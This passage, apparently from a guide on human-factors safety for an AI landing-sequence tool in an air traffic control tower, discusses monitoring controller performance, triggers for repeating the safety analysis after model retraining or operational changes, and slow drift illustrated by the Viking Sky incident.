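so a shift of 5 seconds would stand out clearly. Landings on the same day share the same wind, so the team should look at several days before blaming the model.

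Detecting a change in the controllers' performance takes much longer. At 15 errors in 100 busy hours, the tower would need about

59 / 15 × 100 ≈ 390 busy hours

to see 59 real errors, which is more than three months at four busy hours a day. By then, controllers could have been missing errors for a whole season. Planting errors in regular simulator training would give an earlier warning, although controllers may be more alert in training than at work.

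The director whom Stroeve and colleagues interviewed at the air traffic organisation behind ISA promised constant monitoring of ISA's performance and said that the organisation adds every new threat to a safety plan. However, Stroeve and colleagues found that the organisation had yet to define how to monitor the risks of AI-supported work or learn from experience with it. It collects feedback from controllers only once a year, which would be too slow for a new tool, and the director suggested asking more often at the beginning.

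### When to reopen the analysis

Monitoring is most useful when the team has decided in advance which findings and changes require action. Otherwise, each change may look too small to justify stopping work. The triggers below are examples for ISA.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the landing-time model | Its error rate, and controllers' knowledge of when it fails | Tests on recorded traffic; briefing; a trial with planted errors if the pattern of errors has changed |
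| Designers change the display | How quickly controllers notice a new order | OSD, HAZOP and simulation for the affected steps |
| Traffic rises above 40 movements an hour | Time available for checking | Workload calculation and simulation |
| Approach procedures or aircraft types change | The match between the training data and real traffic | Tests of the model on the new traffic |
| One controller takes over a second position at quiet times | Attention to the strips | Role table and HAZOP |
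| Most controllers on duty have never worked without ISA | Their ability to judge its proposals or manage when it fails | Tests of unaided performance |
| Controllers start using ISA mainly to spot conflicts | The consequences of a missed conflict | HAZOP and training |
| Another airport wants to use ISA | Almost everything | The whole analysis |

Retraining needs particular care because a lower overall error rate can hide new errors. Suppose developers replay 10,000 recorded proposals, and the old model gets 50 wrong while the new one gets 25 wrong. The new model has corrected 40 of the old errors, repeated 10 and introduced 15 in cases the old model got right. Halving the errors may not halve the risk, because controllers may have learned where the old model was unreliable but have no experience of the 15 new errors. The developers should list these cases, look for a pattern and tell the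 controllers about it before the new version enters service.

The director said that the tool would have to pass a checklist or benchmark, involving simulation, whenever developers add new data. That is sensible for the software, but the team should also check whether the update affects any of the assumptions about people, since a model can pass its benchmark while its errors become harder for controllers to spot.

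Changes in how people use a system are harder to catch than the installation of a new model because nobody has to approve them. For example, a supervisor could start planning staff breaks around ISA's predicted landing times without telling anyone. This might be harmless, but the safety case would not cover it. Observing a few shifts every six months would help the team find workarounds and new uses like this one.

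Slow changes may never set off a trigger. In 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost power in a severe storm with 1,374 people on board and nearly ran aground. The generators had too little oil and shut down as the ship pitched and rolled, and the crew then faced an overwhelming number of alarms. ABS attributes part of the problem to small changes over the years combined with declining training, which left the crew to make up for shortcomings in the system. The ship's alarms were not AI, but the same could happen in a tower if each update added a few more warnings to ISA.

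Johnsen and Aminoff include periodic evaluations and control of changes from a human factors perspective among the main tasks once a system is in use. Those evaluations should compare the current work with the conditions in the original safety case, and not only with the previous year. If peak traffic grew by 4% a year from 40 movements an hour, after five years it would reach

40 × 1.04⁵ ≈ 49 movements an hour,

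or 22% more than the controllers handled in the simulator. No single year's increase would look alarming.

The tower also has to decide how to operate while the team repeats the analysis. Switching ISA off as a precaution could be risky at peak time if controllers have lost practice at sequencing without it. The tower could instead cut the number of flights until the new results arrive, or use ISA only in the conditions that the existing tests cover. It should choose between these options before ISA enters service and give a named manager the authority to act, because reducing traffic will be harder once airlines have built their schedules around the extra capacity.
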